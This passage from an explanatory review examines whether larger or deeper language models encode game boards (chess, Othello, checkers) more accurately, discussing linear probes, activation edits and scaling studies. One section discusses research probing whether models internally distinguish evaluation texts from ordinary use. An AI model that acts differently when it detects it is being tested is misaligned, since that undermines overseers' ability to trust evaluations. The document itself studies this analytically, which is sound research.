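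According to the probe card, larger models "tend to develop better board representations". The card lists ranges of 75–99% for the later layers of trained models and 65–71% for models with random weights. These ranges combine all the models, so they don't show which model reached 99% or whether the widest did better than the deepest. The card also doesn't define "larger", so it's unclear whether the claim is about width, depth or both.

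The method looks sound. Each probe is a single linear layer that takes the activations after the dot in a move number. In PGN the dot comes just before White's move, so labelling pieces by colour causes no problem. Every probed model is compared with a version that has random weights. These baselines are lower than the 75% in Karvonen's study, so the trained scores from the two projects aren't directly comparable.

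There are good reasons not to put much weight on the claim. The author field on both cards still contains a placeholder, and neither card cites a paper or an independent review or gives an accuracy for any single model. The list of model files also leaves some doubt about the depth of the widest model. jd0g renamed it from "large-24" to "large-16" to correct its architecture, but a folder with the old name is still there. The file sizes on the card support the correction. The other models take up about 11.4 megabytes per million parameters, so a 24-layer model of width 1,024 would need about 3.5 gigabytes, and the card lists this one at 2.3 gigabytes. A separate 24-layer version of that width was trained for only 184,000 steps, less than a third as long as the others, so any difference between it and them could come from depth or from training time.

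The probes are public, so anyone could run them on new games and publish the missing accuracies. Comparing the 16-layer and 24-layer models of width 512 would extend Karvonen's comparison to greater depth, using probes of the same size. Comparing the three 16-layer models would show the effect of width, but their probes differ in size, so this comparison would need the controls described earlier.

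The equal-parameter pair is the most interesting comparison, and the missing probes affect it most. The published probes for the 36-layer model stop two-thirds of the way through its layers. If the board is easiest to read three-quarters of the way through, as in Karvonen's models, nobody has published a probe for its best layer, and a lower score than the 16 × 768 model's would mean very little. A higher score would still be good evidence for depth, because the deep model would have achieved it with a smaller probe and probably without its best layer.

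The grid also contains two models with nearly equal loss, 36 × 512 and 16 × 1024. Both finished their full training, so the comparison can use their final versions. It needs probes on the last 12 layers of the 36-layer model too, so fitting those would be the most useful addition to the collection.

### Size and the amount of training

A larger model with less training doesn't necessarily encode the board better. *chessLLM*, a hobby project trained on a laptop, has 15 layers of width 768 and 94.4 million parameters, nearly twice as many as Karvonen's 16-layer model. Its probe labels 85.6% of squares correctly, while always guessing the most common contents would get 64.5%. The probe gets about nine squares wrong per board, whereas Karvonen's probes averaged less than one.

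The training was short, at 7,505 steps, but the projects also differ in other ways. The laptop model's input omits move numbers, and the published probe score comes from layer 10 alone. The model card doesn't specify whether the labels were "white" and "black" or "mine" and "yours", and the wrong choice could have lowered the score by many points. The score is still a useful warning against inferring a trend with size from models built in different projects.

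When the model played itself, 99.22% of its moves were legal. Of the 87 illegal moves, 80 were correctly written but not allowed in the position, so the model had learned the notation almost perfectly, and most of its mistakes depended on the board. Against Stockfish, it forfeited 24 of 60 games by making an illegal move. Its developer suggests that Stockfish quickly leads it into unfamiliar positions, where its record of the board gets worse.

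Separating the effect of model size from that of the amount of training requires models that vary in both. To study how training on games affects later reinforcement learning on puzzles, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of Lichess games. For each of 11 amounts of computation, they compared small models trained on many games with large models trained on few.

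At every amount of computation, one model size predicted moves best, and both smaller and larger models did worse. The best chess models were smaller and trained on more tokens than the usual rule for language models recommends, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The difference from this rule shrank as computation increased. Puzzle scores were highest at nearly the same model sizes that minimized the loss. A larger chess model can therefore be worse than a smaller one trained with the same amount of computation, and its board encoding might be worse as well.

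Shen and colleagues summarise their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five values come from fitting the formula to the results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula has no term for shape, so it treats two models with equal N and D as equivalent whatever their depth and width.

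The models allow some separate tests of depth and width. At a width of 512, there are versions with 6, 8 and 12 layers, and at a width of 768 there are versions with 12 and 24. The comparison between 12 and 24 layers isolates depth especially well because the number and size of the attention heads stay the same. For width, there are 6-layer models with widths of 256, 384 and 512, and 12-layer models with widths of 512 and 768. All the sizes share one maximum learning rate, though, so these comparisons could favour the models it suits best.

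The study measures move prediction and puzzle solving, and its main analysis doesn't include board probes. Loss on games predicted how well a model would solve puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between −0.93 and −0.99. Better tracking of the board might explain part of that relationship, but so might better judgement of positions, as the ChessBench models show. Probing the models before and after reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations.

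Many of the models are public. Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* lists 28 of them with 680 saved versions from reinforcement learning, and a companion collection holds the models they started from. Four of these starting models used about the same compute, 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the standard estimate of six per parameter per token: 20 million parameters with 53 billion tokens, 50 million with 23 billion, 200 million with 5.3 billion, and 680 million with 1.6 billion. Some starting models also share a token count, such as the 20-million and 200-million models trained on 5.3 billion tokens. Fitting probes to both sets would show whether larger models encode the board better when data is fixed, and whether any of that benefit remains when compute is fixed instead.

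The chess models in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) range from 1 to 160 million parameters and from 3 to 24 layers. Some were trained on lines of text that give the moves of a game followed by the final position. One could test these models without a probe by giving them the moves and counting the squares they get right when they write out the board. But this test would show how size affects a skill that training directly rewards.

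The models by Shen and colleagues learned from moves alone, but their notation makes tracking unusually easy. Each move has four tokens, for the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and any special event such as castling. To determine what is on f4, a network needs only the last move that affected f4. If a knight arrived there, the move includes a token for the knight, and if a piece left, the square is empty. With UCI, the network would have to trace the piece through its earlier moves, and with PGN it might have to work out which rook moved. If the deeper models in this family still encoded the board more accurately than the shallower ones, it would probably not be because tracing the pieces takes more steps.

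## Othello, checkers and pretrained language models of different sizes

Karvonen's smaller chess model already has 8 layers and encodes almost every square correctly, so his comparison shows little about what the first few layers add. Experiments on Othello and checkers include models with a single layer. Studies of general-purpose language models cover a far wider range of sizes but control much less for other differences between the models.

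### Othello networks with one to eight layers

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with 1 to 8 layers and either 1 or 8 attention heads per layer. The training data was more than 20 million games of random legal moves. They fitted a linear probe after every layer, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table shows the results for the network with 8 layers and 8 heads.

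| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly | 90.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Wrong squares per board | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

From layer 2 to layer 6, each layer removes between 41% and 47% of the remaining errors, after which accuracy stops rising. This steady progress makes sense in Othello, because whether a disc flips depends on the colours of the discs around it, which depend on earlier flips.

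The shallower networks follow nearly the same curve but stop earlier. A probe on the first layer does about as well whether the network has 1, 4 or 8 layers. A 4-layer network should therefore reach about 98% at its last layer, as the 8-layer network does at layer 4. Extra layers let probes recover the board more accurately at later layers, but they don't improve the results at early ones. Hazineh and colleagues judged the match from plotted curves, so there may be differences of about a percentage point.

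When networks have the same width, comparing them at the same layer also holds the layer's parameter count and the probe's size fixed. At a width of 512, the 8-layer network has another 22 million parameters in its later layers, but probes recover the board no more accurately from its first layer than from the only layer of the 1-layer network. Total size therefore doesn't help by itself. It is unclear why accuracy rises from one layer to the next, since each layer adds both a step of computation and 3.1 million parameters.

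Much of the 91% accuracy after one layer is easy to get. Garg found that knowing who placed each disc, without working out any flips, is enough to label 81% of squares correctly. If the same is true of these games, the first layer closes about half of the gap between 81% and perfect accuracy. The attention heads may supply the information about who placed each disc. In the first four layers of the large network, most heads attend only to the mover's own earlier moves or only to the opponent's, which is the information needed to record this. Heads of both kinds also appear in the 1-layer network.

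The smallest network, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move in 94.9% of 29,500 test predictions. Hazineh and colleagues give figures for four other networks, which scored between 98.6% and 99.9%. A network can get about six squares wrong per board and still play legally 95% of the time, because it only has to find one legal move, and errors elsewhere may not affect that move. Hazineh and colleagues' interventions also suggest that the 1-layer network doesn't use its encoded board at all.

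Accuracy depends on the layer number in Othello but on relative depth in chess, where Karvonen's 16-layer model needed 12 layers to match the accuracy his 8-layer model reached at layer 6. These results seem to conflict, but the two comparisons cover different ranges of depth. The Othello networks keep improving until layer 6, so even the deepest has only two layers left after that. A network without spare layers has to start computing the board state in its first layers, whereas Karvonen's larger model could spread that computation over more layers.

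The training data could also matter. In random Othello games every legal move is equally likely, so a network needs only the board to make the best possible prediction. A network trained on human chess games also benefits from recognising openings and estimating the players' skill, and its early layers may do some of that work. Training a 16-layer Othello network on the same random games would help separate these explanations. If its representation of the board were complete by layer 6, the difference would come from the games or the data. If it were not complete until layer 12, networks probably spread the computation over more layers when more are available.

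### Checkers with very few games

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers on 22,607 checkers games between people. All four networks had a width of 512, 8 heads per layer and the same training settings. They processed the games one character at a time in a notation that numbers the 32 playable squares. For example, "15x22" means that the piece on square 15 captures and lands on square 22. The notation omits the captured piece's square, which is 18 here.

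Linear probes labelled each playable square "mine", "yours" or "empty". To measure legality, Joshi and colleagues had each network generate 100 games and counted a game as legal only if every character in it was valid.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 25 |
| Probe accuracy at layer 1 | 72.6% | 77.4% | 79.5% | 78.3% |
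| Probe accuracy at layer 2 | – | 79.2% | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Probe accuracy at layer 4 | – | – | 80% | 81.2% |
| Best layer | 72.6% | 79.2% | 80% | 86.6% |
| Best layer with random weights | 76.1% | 76.4% | 76.1% | 75.7% |
| Legal games after 300,000 steps | 0% | 6% | 90% | 99% |
| Legal games after 600,000 steps | 0% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more parameters help a network learn a better world model. The best accuracy rises with size, but depth and parameter count vary together across the networks, so the results can't show which is responsible.

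The pattern by layer is similar to Othello's. At layers 1 and 2, the networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers are within about two percentage points of each other in accuracy, and the deepest isn't always ahead. Most of the 8-layer network's advantage appears after layer 4, as its accuracy rises from 81.2% to 86.6% at layer 7.

This gain probably has little to do with tracing pieces through long chains of moves. The last event on a square determines its label, as in Shen and colleagues' chess notation, because the turn shows which side made each move. The probe's labels also ignore whether a piece has become a king, the one fact about a piece that the model would have to trace through its later moves.

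The 1-layer checkers network did worse than an untrained one, and from 5,000 steps onwards its 100 games contained no legal moves. In Othello, one layer was enough for 95% legal moves. The checkers network failed even on the first move, where it could have repeated a common opening, so this looks more like a failure of training or sampling than a limit on what one layer can compute. The 2-layer network had a similar problem for most of its training. Its 100 games contained 7 legal moves after 100,000 steps, 367 after 300,000 and 4,693 after 600,000. By then it did nearly as well as the 8-layer network, so stopping at 300,000 steps would have made depth look decisive for legal play.

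Memorisation is a bigger concern here than in chess. At 100 sequences per step, 600,000 steps amount to more than 2,600 passes through the games, and the largest network has nearly three parameters for every character of its training data. A network could score 100% by reproducing memorised games, and Joshi and colleagues don't report how many of the generated games were new. The probe on the 8-layer network still gets more than four of the 32 squares wrong on an average board. Memorisation would explain how this network makes no illegal moves despite the probe's errors, but the network might instead store the board in a form that a linear probe can't read.

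Joshi and colleagues also trained an 8-layer network on 16 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only about four times, so it had much less opportunity to memorise them. Its best probe accuracy was 87.2%, slightly above the 86.6% for the network trained on human games. However, it produced only around 100 legal moves even after 600,000 steps, while the network trained on human games produced 4,808.

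A poor internal representation of the board probably doesn't explain the low count. If the count also comes from 100 generated games, the network usually failed on its second move, when nearly every piece was still on its starting square. Joshi and colleagues note that their test is strict, because one wrong character ends a game. Whatever the cause, these two networks of the same size have similar probe accuracies but very different rates of legal play, so legal play is a poor substitute for probing when comparing sizes. The probe accuracies aren't perfectly comparable, because each kind of game needs its own baseline.

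The board also appears at different layers in the two networks. The network trained on random games scores 74.9% at layer 3, no better than a network with random weights, then jumps to 87.0% by layer 5. The network trained on human games improves gradually up to layer 7. Both have the same shape, so the choice of training games alone can change the layer where the board appears. This makes it more plausible that some of the difference between Othello and chess comes from the training data.

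### Pretrained language models that learn Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models to predict Othello moves. They started some versions from weights learned from ordinary text and trained others from scratch. The table shows how often the versions trained from scratch chose an illegal move. The last column comes from a harder test in which a model had to produce two moves in a row.

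| Model | 20,000 random games | 2 million random games | All 23.8 million, two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 26.8% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| BART (base version) | 31.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| T5 (base version) | 28.7% | 10.1% | 3.4% |
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | 23.7% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 35.4% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 34.4% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 37.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% |

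Yuan and Søgaard also trained small, medium and large versions of each model on 20,000 games. Errors fell with size on both human and random games, and fell more on the random ones. This is their best evidence that size matters, because models from the same family have much more in common than models from different families.

The comparison between families doesn't show the same trend. With 20,000 random games, all three of the 7-billion-parameter models made more errors than the smallest GPT-2. With the full set, every model's error rate on single moves fell below 0.1%, which left little room for a larger model to do better. The two-move test leaves more room, but LLaMA-2 did slightly worse on it than GPT-2.

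Many things other than size could explain the order. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 read their input with a separate encoder network, while the other four models have a single stack of layers. Yuan and Søgaard trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral only through LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay frozen, which left far fewer than 7 billion parameters able to adapt to Othello. They used default training settings for every model, and these may suit some models better than others. Pretraining on text often made results worse. For example, GPT-2's error rate after 2 million games was 14.1% when it started from its pretrained weights and 10.4% from scratch.

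Yuan and Søgaard base their claim about the board on a separate experiment. They took the final-layer vectors that two models produced for the same games, found a linear map that aligned one set with the other, and measured how similar the aligned vectors were. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they interpreted as evidence that the models learn the same features of the board.

This result doesn't show whether larger models encode the board better, because the seven model pairs come from different families. Similarity also doesn't follow size. LLaMA-2 and Mistral have about the same number of parameters and the same basic design, but their similarity was between 73% and 80%, while BART and Mistral, which differ much more in size and design, reached 97%.

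The method also doesn't compare the vectors with an actual board. Two models could look similar because both encode the number of moves played or the square of the latest disc. Yuan and Søgaard used the versions trained on 20,000 games. Of these, the ones trained on random games chose an illegal move at least 23.7% of the time. High similarity therefore doesn't rule out that the models track the position poorly.

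Results from ordinary text are another reason for caution. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether pairs of models place the same texts close together and the same texts far apart. The correlation was about 0.53 over all texts but only about 0.10 when each text was compared with its nearest 0.5%. Othello positions that differ by a single disc would probably be close neighbours, so two models could arrange games similarly overall but differ on the individual squares that a board probe tests.

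### Place names in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark extended the study of world models to general-purpose language models. They gave Llama-2 models place names and fitted linear probes to predict the places' coordinates. For places in New York City, the probe's R² was 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Based on these raw scores, the larger model seems to have a clearly better map of the city.

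Garg tested how well the names alone predict the coordinates, using counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name and no language model. For New York City, this baseline reached an R² of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model's score is below this interval and the larger model's is inside it. Many names in the data contain a borough or a number, and the larger model may just preserve these clues in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. Because the names alone can produce scores this high, the increase of 0.14 in R² is not evidence of a better map.

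The broader claim about geography holds up better. The floors are higher for places worldwide (0.61) and in the United States (0.46), as one might expect when neighbouring places share a language and naming habits. But the published probes close between 63% and 77% of the gap between these floors and a perfect score, so models at these scales must encode something about location beyond the spelling of the names.

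Even a clear gain above the floor would not show whether depth, width or the larger probe caused it. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers of width 8,192, compared with 32 layers of width 4,096, so it is both deeper and wider, and a linear probe on it has twice as many weights.

### The best layer in larger models

The layer where a probe works best can also change with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied whether a probe can distinguish texts that test a model from texts that come from its ordinary use. The table shows the score at each model's best layer. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

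| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best score | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 |
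| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 |

The best layer is near the end of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models but much earlier in the largest ones. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole text that is available from the early layers on.

The method suggests a simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's result. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 means the first layer. Manek's probes read the input to each layer, and the input to the first layer is the stored vector for each token, before attention has combined any of them. He then averages the probe's score over all the tokens in the text, so the score at this depth can only depend on which tokens the text contains, not on their order or context.

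A score of 0.754 from word choice alone is a floor in Garg's sense, and only four of the other ten models exceed it. The best layer in this model may have moved to the start because the later layers contained no stronger signal for the probe, rather than because the model had learned to recognise tests sooner. Reporting the best layer without a floor can therefore make a weak signal look like a change in how a model works.

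Manek's scores count against the idea that a property must become easier to read as models grow. They fall steadily with size in Gemma and go up and down in Qwen. The test used 200 texts of each kind, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.024, so the gap between the two largest Qwen models could easily be chance. The drop from 0.792 to 0.690 between 3 and 7 billion parameters is much too large to be chance. Because the score rises between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and then falls, a comparison of only two sizes could have suggested either trend, depending on which two were tested. Karvonen's chess comparison also has only two sizes.

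### What comparisons within a model family can show

One clear exception in a public model family is enough to refute the claim that some property always improves with size. But the cause of a difference between models in the family is hard to identify, because developers usually change depth, width and training settings together. Models from different families also differ in training data and post-training.

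Such differences also affect the geometry of a model's activations and weights, or how its vectors spread out and how far apart they lie. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that batch size, the amount of text in each training step, affects how many directions the model's output matrix effectively uses. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that the geometry passes through three phases during pretraining, so two models may differ because one is further along. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a text's tokens resemble those in a branching tree. It found that the number of parameters alone was a weak predictor of this resemblance, and that the combination of model family,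 type of text and layer mattered more.

The Pythia models, built for studies of this kind, remove one of these problems because every size was trained on the same text in the same order. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave five Pythia models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by some distracting text and a question about one of the names. This is a very simple form of state tracking, since the model must keep each name's task available but never has to update it. They then used a linear probe on a middle layer to predict the right task. With six pairs in the list, random guessing among the listed tasks is right 16.7% of the time.

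The probe's accuracy was at or barely above that level on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 65% and 71% on those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. Accuracy therefore rises sharply somewhere between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then hardly changes up to 6.9 billion.

The probe failed on the 410-million-parameter model, which has 24 layers of width 1,024. The 1-billion-parameter model has only 16 layers, of width 2,048, so a shortage of layers can't explain the failure. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has the same number of layers as the 410-million-parameter one but is wider. The improvement could come from the greater width or from the parameters it adds.

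Ravulapalli and Chadha also probed a fixed middle layer in this comparison, which would underestimate the smaller models if their best layer is elsewhere. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best layer scored almost 32 points higher than the last one, about five times the range among the three larger models. Probing every layer of the two smaller models would show whether they lack the information or hold it at a different depth.

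Their results for OLMo-2, another public family, don't show a benefit from size. The probe finished at 2.33 times chance on the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.58 times chance on the 13-billion one. But the code that produced these figures isn't in the published release, so readers can't check which layers they come from.

Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* reports a boundary at the same width. It tested whether the distances between a layer's vectors depend mainly on the directions that the output matrix uses. Pythia models up to a width of 1,024 gradually lost this property during training, while larger ones kept it. Xu has since rewritten the paper around a different question, under the title *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, so the finding about size needs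 independent confirmation. In Pythia, every model wider than 1,024 also has more parameters than the narrower ones. Separating the effects of width and parameter count would require models with equal parameter counts but different widths, such as the 36 × 512 and 16 × 768 chess models.

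## Do larger models use the board they encode?

A probe measures what a classifier can find in a model's activations, but the model may not use all of it to choose a move. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, a second holds i + j + k, and a third holds k. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the answer comes entirely from the second unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would not change the answer.

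Each layer of a chess model adds its output to the residual stream. If layer 6 writes the board there, a probe can still read it at later layers even if none of them uses it, unless one of them cancels it out. A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' vectors, but replacing those vectors didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

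Researchers test whether a model uses its encoded board by changing the activations and checking whether its moves change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that such an edit should be complete and selective. Deleting a pawn from c2, for example, should remove every trace of that pawn and leave the other pieces unchanged.

### Deleting a piece

Karvonen first found the model's most likely move in a position, such as advancing the pawn from c2 to c3. He then took the probe's direction for "my pawn" on c2, scaled it to length 1 and subtracted it from the residual stream at several layers:

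x′ = x − α · p

Here x is the activation vector, p is the probe's direction and α is the strength of the edit. The transcript stayed the same, so it still implied a pawn on c2. Karvonen sampled five moves from the edited model and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn.

He explains in his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that he deleted the piece the model was about to move because most legal moves stay legal when a random piece disappears. With a random piece, even an edit with no effect would score well. The table shows the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

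| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, original board | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| No edit, altered board | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Edit, altered board | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Edit, original board | 81.8% | 85.4% |

Without the edit, most sampled moves are illegal on the altered board, usually because they use the missing piece. The edit removes 84% of these illegal moves in the smaller model and 87% in the larger one.

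Both models seem to use the board they encode, because after the edit they make some moves that are legal only on the altered board. For example, a queen on d3 can move to c2 only if the pawn there has gone. The share of the edited 8-layer model's moves that are legal is 8.6 percentage points higher on the altered board than on the original, so at least 8.6% of its moves must be legal only on the altered board. For the 16-layer model, the minimum is 6.6%. Without the edit, at most 0.2% of either model's moves were illegal on the original board. A high score on the altered board would be weaker evidence by itself, because the probe's direction might simply encode a tendency to move the c2 pawn. Subtracting it would then make the model choose another piece, usually legally.

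The 1.6-point difference between the two models on the altered board is too large to attribute to the choice of positions. It is about 2.8 standard errors if the five moves from a position always succeed or fail together, and about 6.3 if they are independent. But Karvonen edited four layers of the smaller model at a strength of 1.5 and five layers of the larger one at 2.0, and he reported the best result he found for each without an exhaustive search.

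These settings can affect the result much more than 1.6 points. When Karvonen chose the best strength separately for each move, he could get legal moves about 98% of the time. He also edited the 8-layer model at one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

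Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 6 lowers the score by 8.3 points, five times the difference between the models. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the larger model uses its board more. Even if the difference is real, it may arise because the larger model's more accurate probe gives a better direction to subtract.

Deleting the c2 pawn also made White's other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Some of the remaining illegal moves may therefore come from damage to the rest of the board, and Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the crude edit or a poor internal board caused them.

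### Playing strength after random moves

Karvonen also tested whether the models use their estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 separately for 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding this vector to a model's activations should make it predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make it predict those of weaker players.

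He then had the models play Stockfish at level 0, both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves. The table shows their scores over 5,000 games per setting.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 49.6% | 69.6% |
| Normal start, vector added | 54.8% | 72.3% |
| Normal start, vector subtracted | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| After random moves | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| After random moves, vector added | 31.3% | 43.2% |
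| After random moves, vector subtracted | 3.6% | 5.9% |

After random moves, the larger model loses almost all of its advantage, and the remaining gap of one point could be due to chance. Adding the skill vector doubles the smaller model's score and multiplies the larger one's by 2.6, widening the gap to almost 12 points.

Karvonen suggests that the larger model may have more latent ability but not show it because it is imitating weak players. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between beginners, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The vector helps less from the normal starting position, perhaps because the average rating in the training games, 1690 Elo, is already above the models' level.

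The larger model may gain more from the vector because it loses more to random moves, not because it is more responsive. Random moves lower the 8-layer model's score by 33.9 points and the 16-layer model's by 52.9, and the vector recovers 46% and 50% of these losses, respectively. With the vector, both models score a little over 60% of what they score from the normal start. The latent ability may therefore just be the playing strength the larger model already shows in ordinary games.

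The larger model may also have a better skill vector. When Karvonen took the vector from the skill probe instead of the averages, the best scores after random moves were 24.7% for the smaller model and 42.2% for the larger one. These were 6.6 and 1.0 points lower than with the averages, so the gap between the models widened from 11.9 to 17.5 points. The layers and strengths differed between the models in this comparison too.

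These results don't directly test whether the models use the board they encode, because the skill vector changes the skill estimate. The larger model could play better by judging positions better, without tracking the pieces any more accurately. The experiment does show that a model's score on unfamiliar boards can greatly understate its ability. Without the skill vector, the two models would have looked about equally good after random moves.

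### One layer and four layers in Othello

Hazineh and colleagues compared networks of different depths, across a range where the board's role in choosing moves seems to change. They replaced the whole encoded board instead of deleting one piece. They took a position with two possible moves, A and B, and ran the network on the game that continued with B. At one layer, they changed the activations so that the probe would decode the board after A. If the network uses the encoded board, its scores for the next move should then resemble those it gives after A.

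They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. They compared the average similarity over 50 games with and without the edit, because boards one move apart can produce similar scores anyway.

In the 8-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probe was most accurate there. The network with 4 layers and one attention head gave similar results. In the 1-layer network, the edits did not bring the scores closer to those for the other board, even though a probe could read about 91% of the squares from that network.

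This is the clearest case of depth changing whether a network uses the board it encodes, though depth hardly affects how well a probe can read the board at a given layer.

The likely reason is that the 1-layer network has no layers after the one the probe reads. Only the final matrix follows, and it can do little more than compute weighted sums. Whether an Othello move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as an opposing disc next to the empty square with one's own disc behind it. A weighted sum can't reliably detect such combinations, so even a perfectly encoded board would be of little use at that point. The last layers of the 8-layer network have a similar problem, because little computation remains after them.

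The 1-layer network might still use a partial board inside its only layer. Attention could gather information about the discs, and the MLP could then use it to find legal moves. Editing the vector between these two steps would test this, whereas Hazineh and colleagues edited the layer's output.

The Othello evidence has other limits. The comparison between networks consists of colour maps over 50 games, with no measure of how much the networks differ. The 4-layer network also has four times as many layer parameters as the 1-layer one, so depth isn't the only difference. The similarity between the 4-layer and 8-layer networks suggests that most of the benefit of adding layers comes by the fourth. Both of Karvonen's chess models are therefore probably too deep to show this effect, although chess may need more layers than Othello.

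### Where edits work best

The Othello results suggest that a network may use its board before the layer where a probe reads it best. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested this kind of edit in chess on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 12 layers of width 768 on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. Like Karvonen, they deleted the piece the model was about to move.

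They added up the probabilities that the model gave to all tokens that could form part of a legal move on the altered board, rather than sampling moves. This total averaged 41.0% without an edit and 88.8% over 498,058 edits. The often-quoted success rate of 88% is therefore an average probability, and the total was much lower for some edits.

A control shows that the direction of the edit matters. Adding a random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction. Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders. A probe on the autoencoders' features labelled up to 88% of squares correctly, but the edits raised the legal probability only slightly above its level without an edit. Evidently, being able to read the board from these features doesn't guarantee a useful way to change it.

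In the January 2026 preprint of the same article, which is not peer-reviewed, the probe was most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but the edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Edits before layer 3 had little effect, and edits after layer 7 became less successful.

The preprint explains that an edit fails if it comes before the model has encoded the relevant information or after the model has used it. For example, if an edit removes a pawn on c2 too early, a later layer can still add it. Once a layer has used the pawn to compute the move, deleting the pawn no longer affects that move. The best layer for an edit therefore comes after the model has encoded most of the board and before it has used much of it. Karvonen's single-layer edits follow the same pattern, as their success rises up to layer 5 and then falls.

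This matters for ranking models by their best probe score. Suppose a deeper model encodes the board more accurately than a shallower one at its best layer, but has already computed its move by that layer. The extra accuracy would come too late to improve the move. The two models might even encode the board equally accurately at the layers where they use it. Karvonen's scores of 99.1% and 99.6% come from each model's best layer, and he reports single-layer edits only for the smaller model, so his results can't rule this out.

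A fairer comparison would measure probe accuracy at the layers where edits have the greatest effect and report it alongside the best score. Finding those layers requires running the edit at every layer of every model, but this takes much less compute than training new models because the existing networks and probes can be reused.

The choice of layer may also explain an apparent disagreement with Balogh and Jelasity, who found no causal role for the probed board in most of their chess models. In one of their tests, an opponent plays White and always chooses the legal move that makes the probe's board least accurate. If the model relied on that board, this opponent should provoke more illegal replies than one that moves at random. It provoked fewer for all 12 models trained on random games. With 10 million training games and ordinary next-token prediction, for example, it provoked an illegal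 reply in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves.

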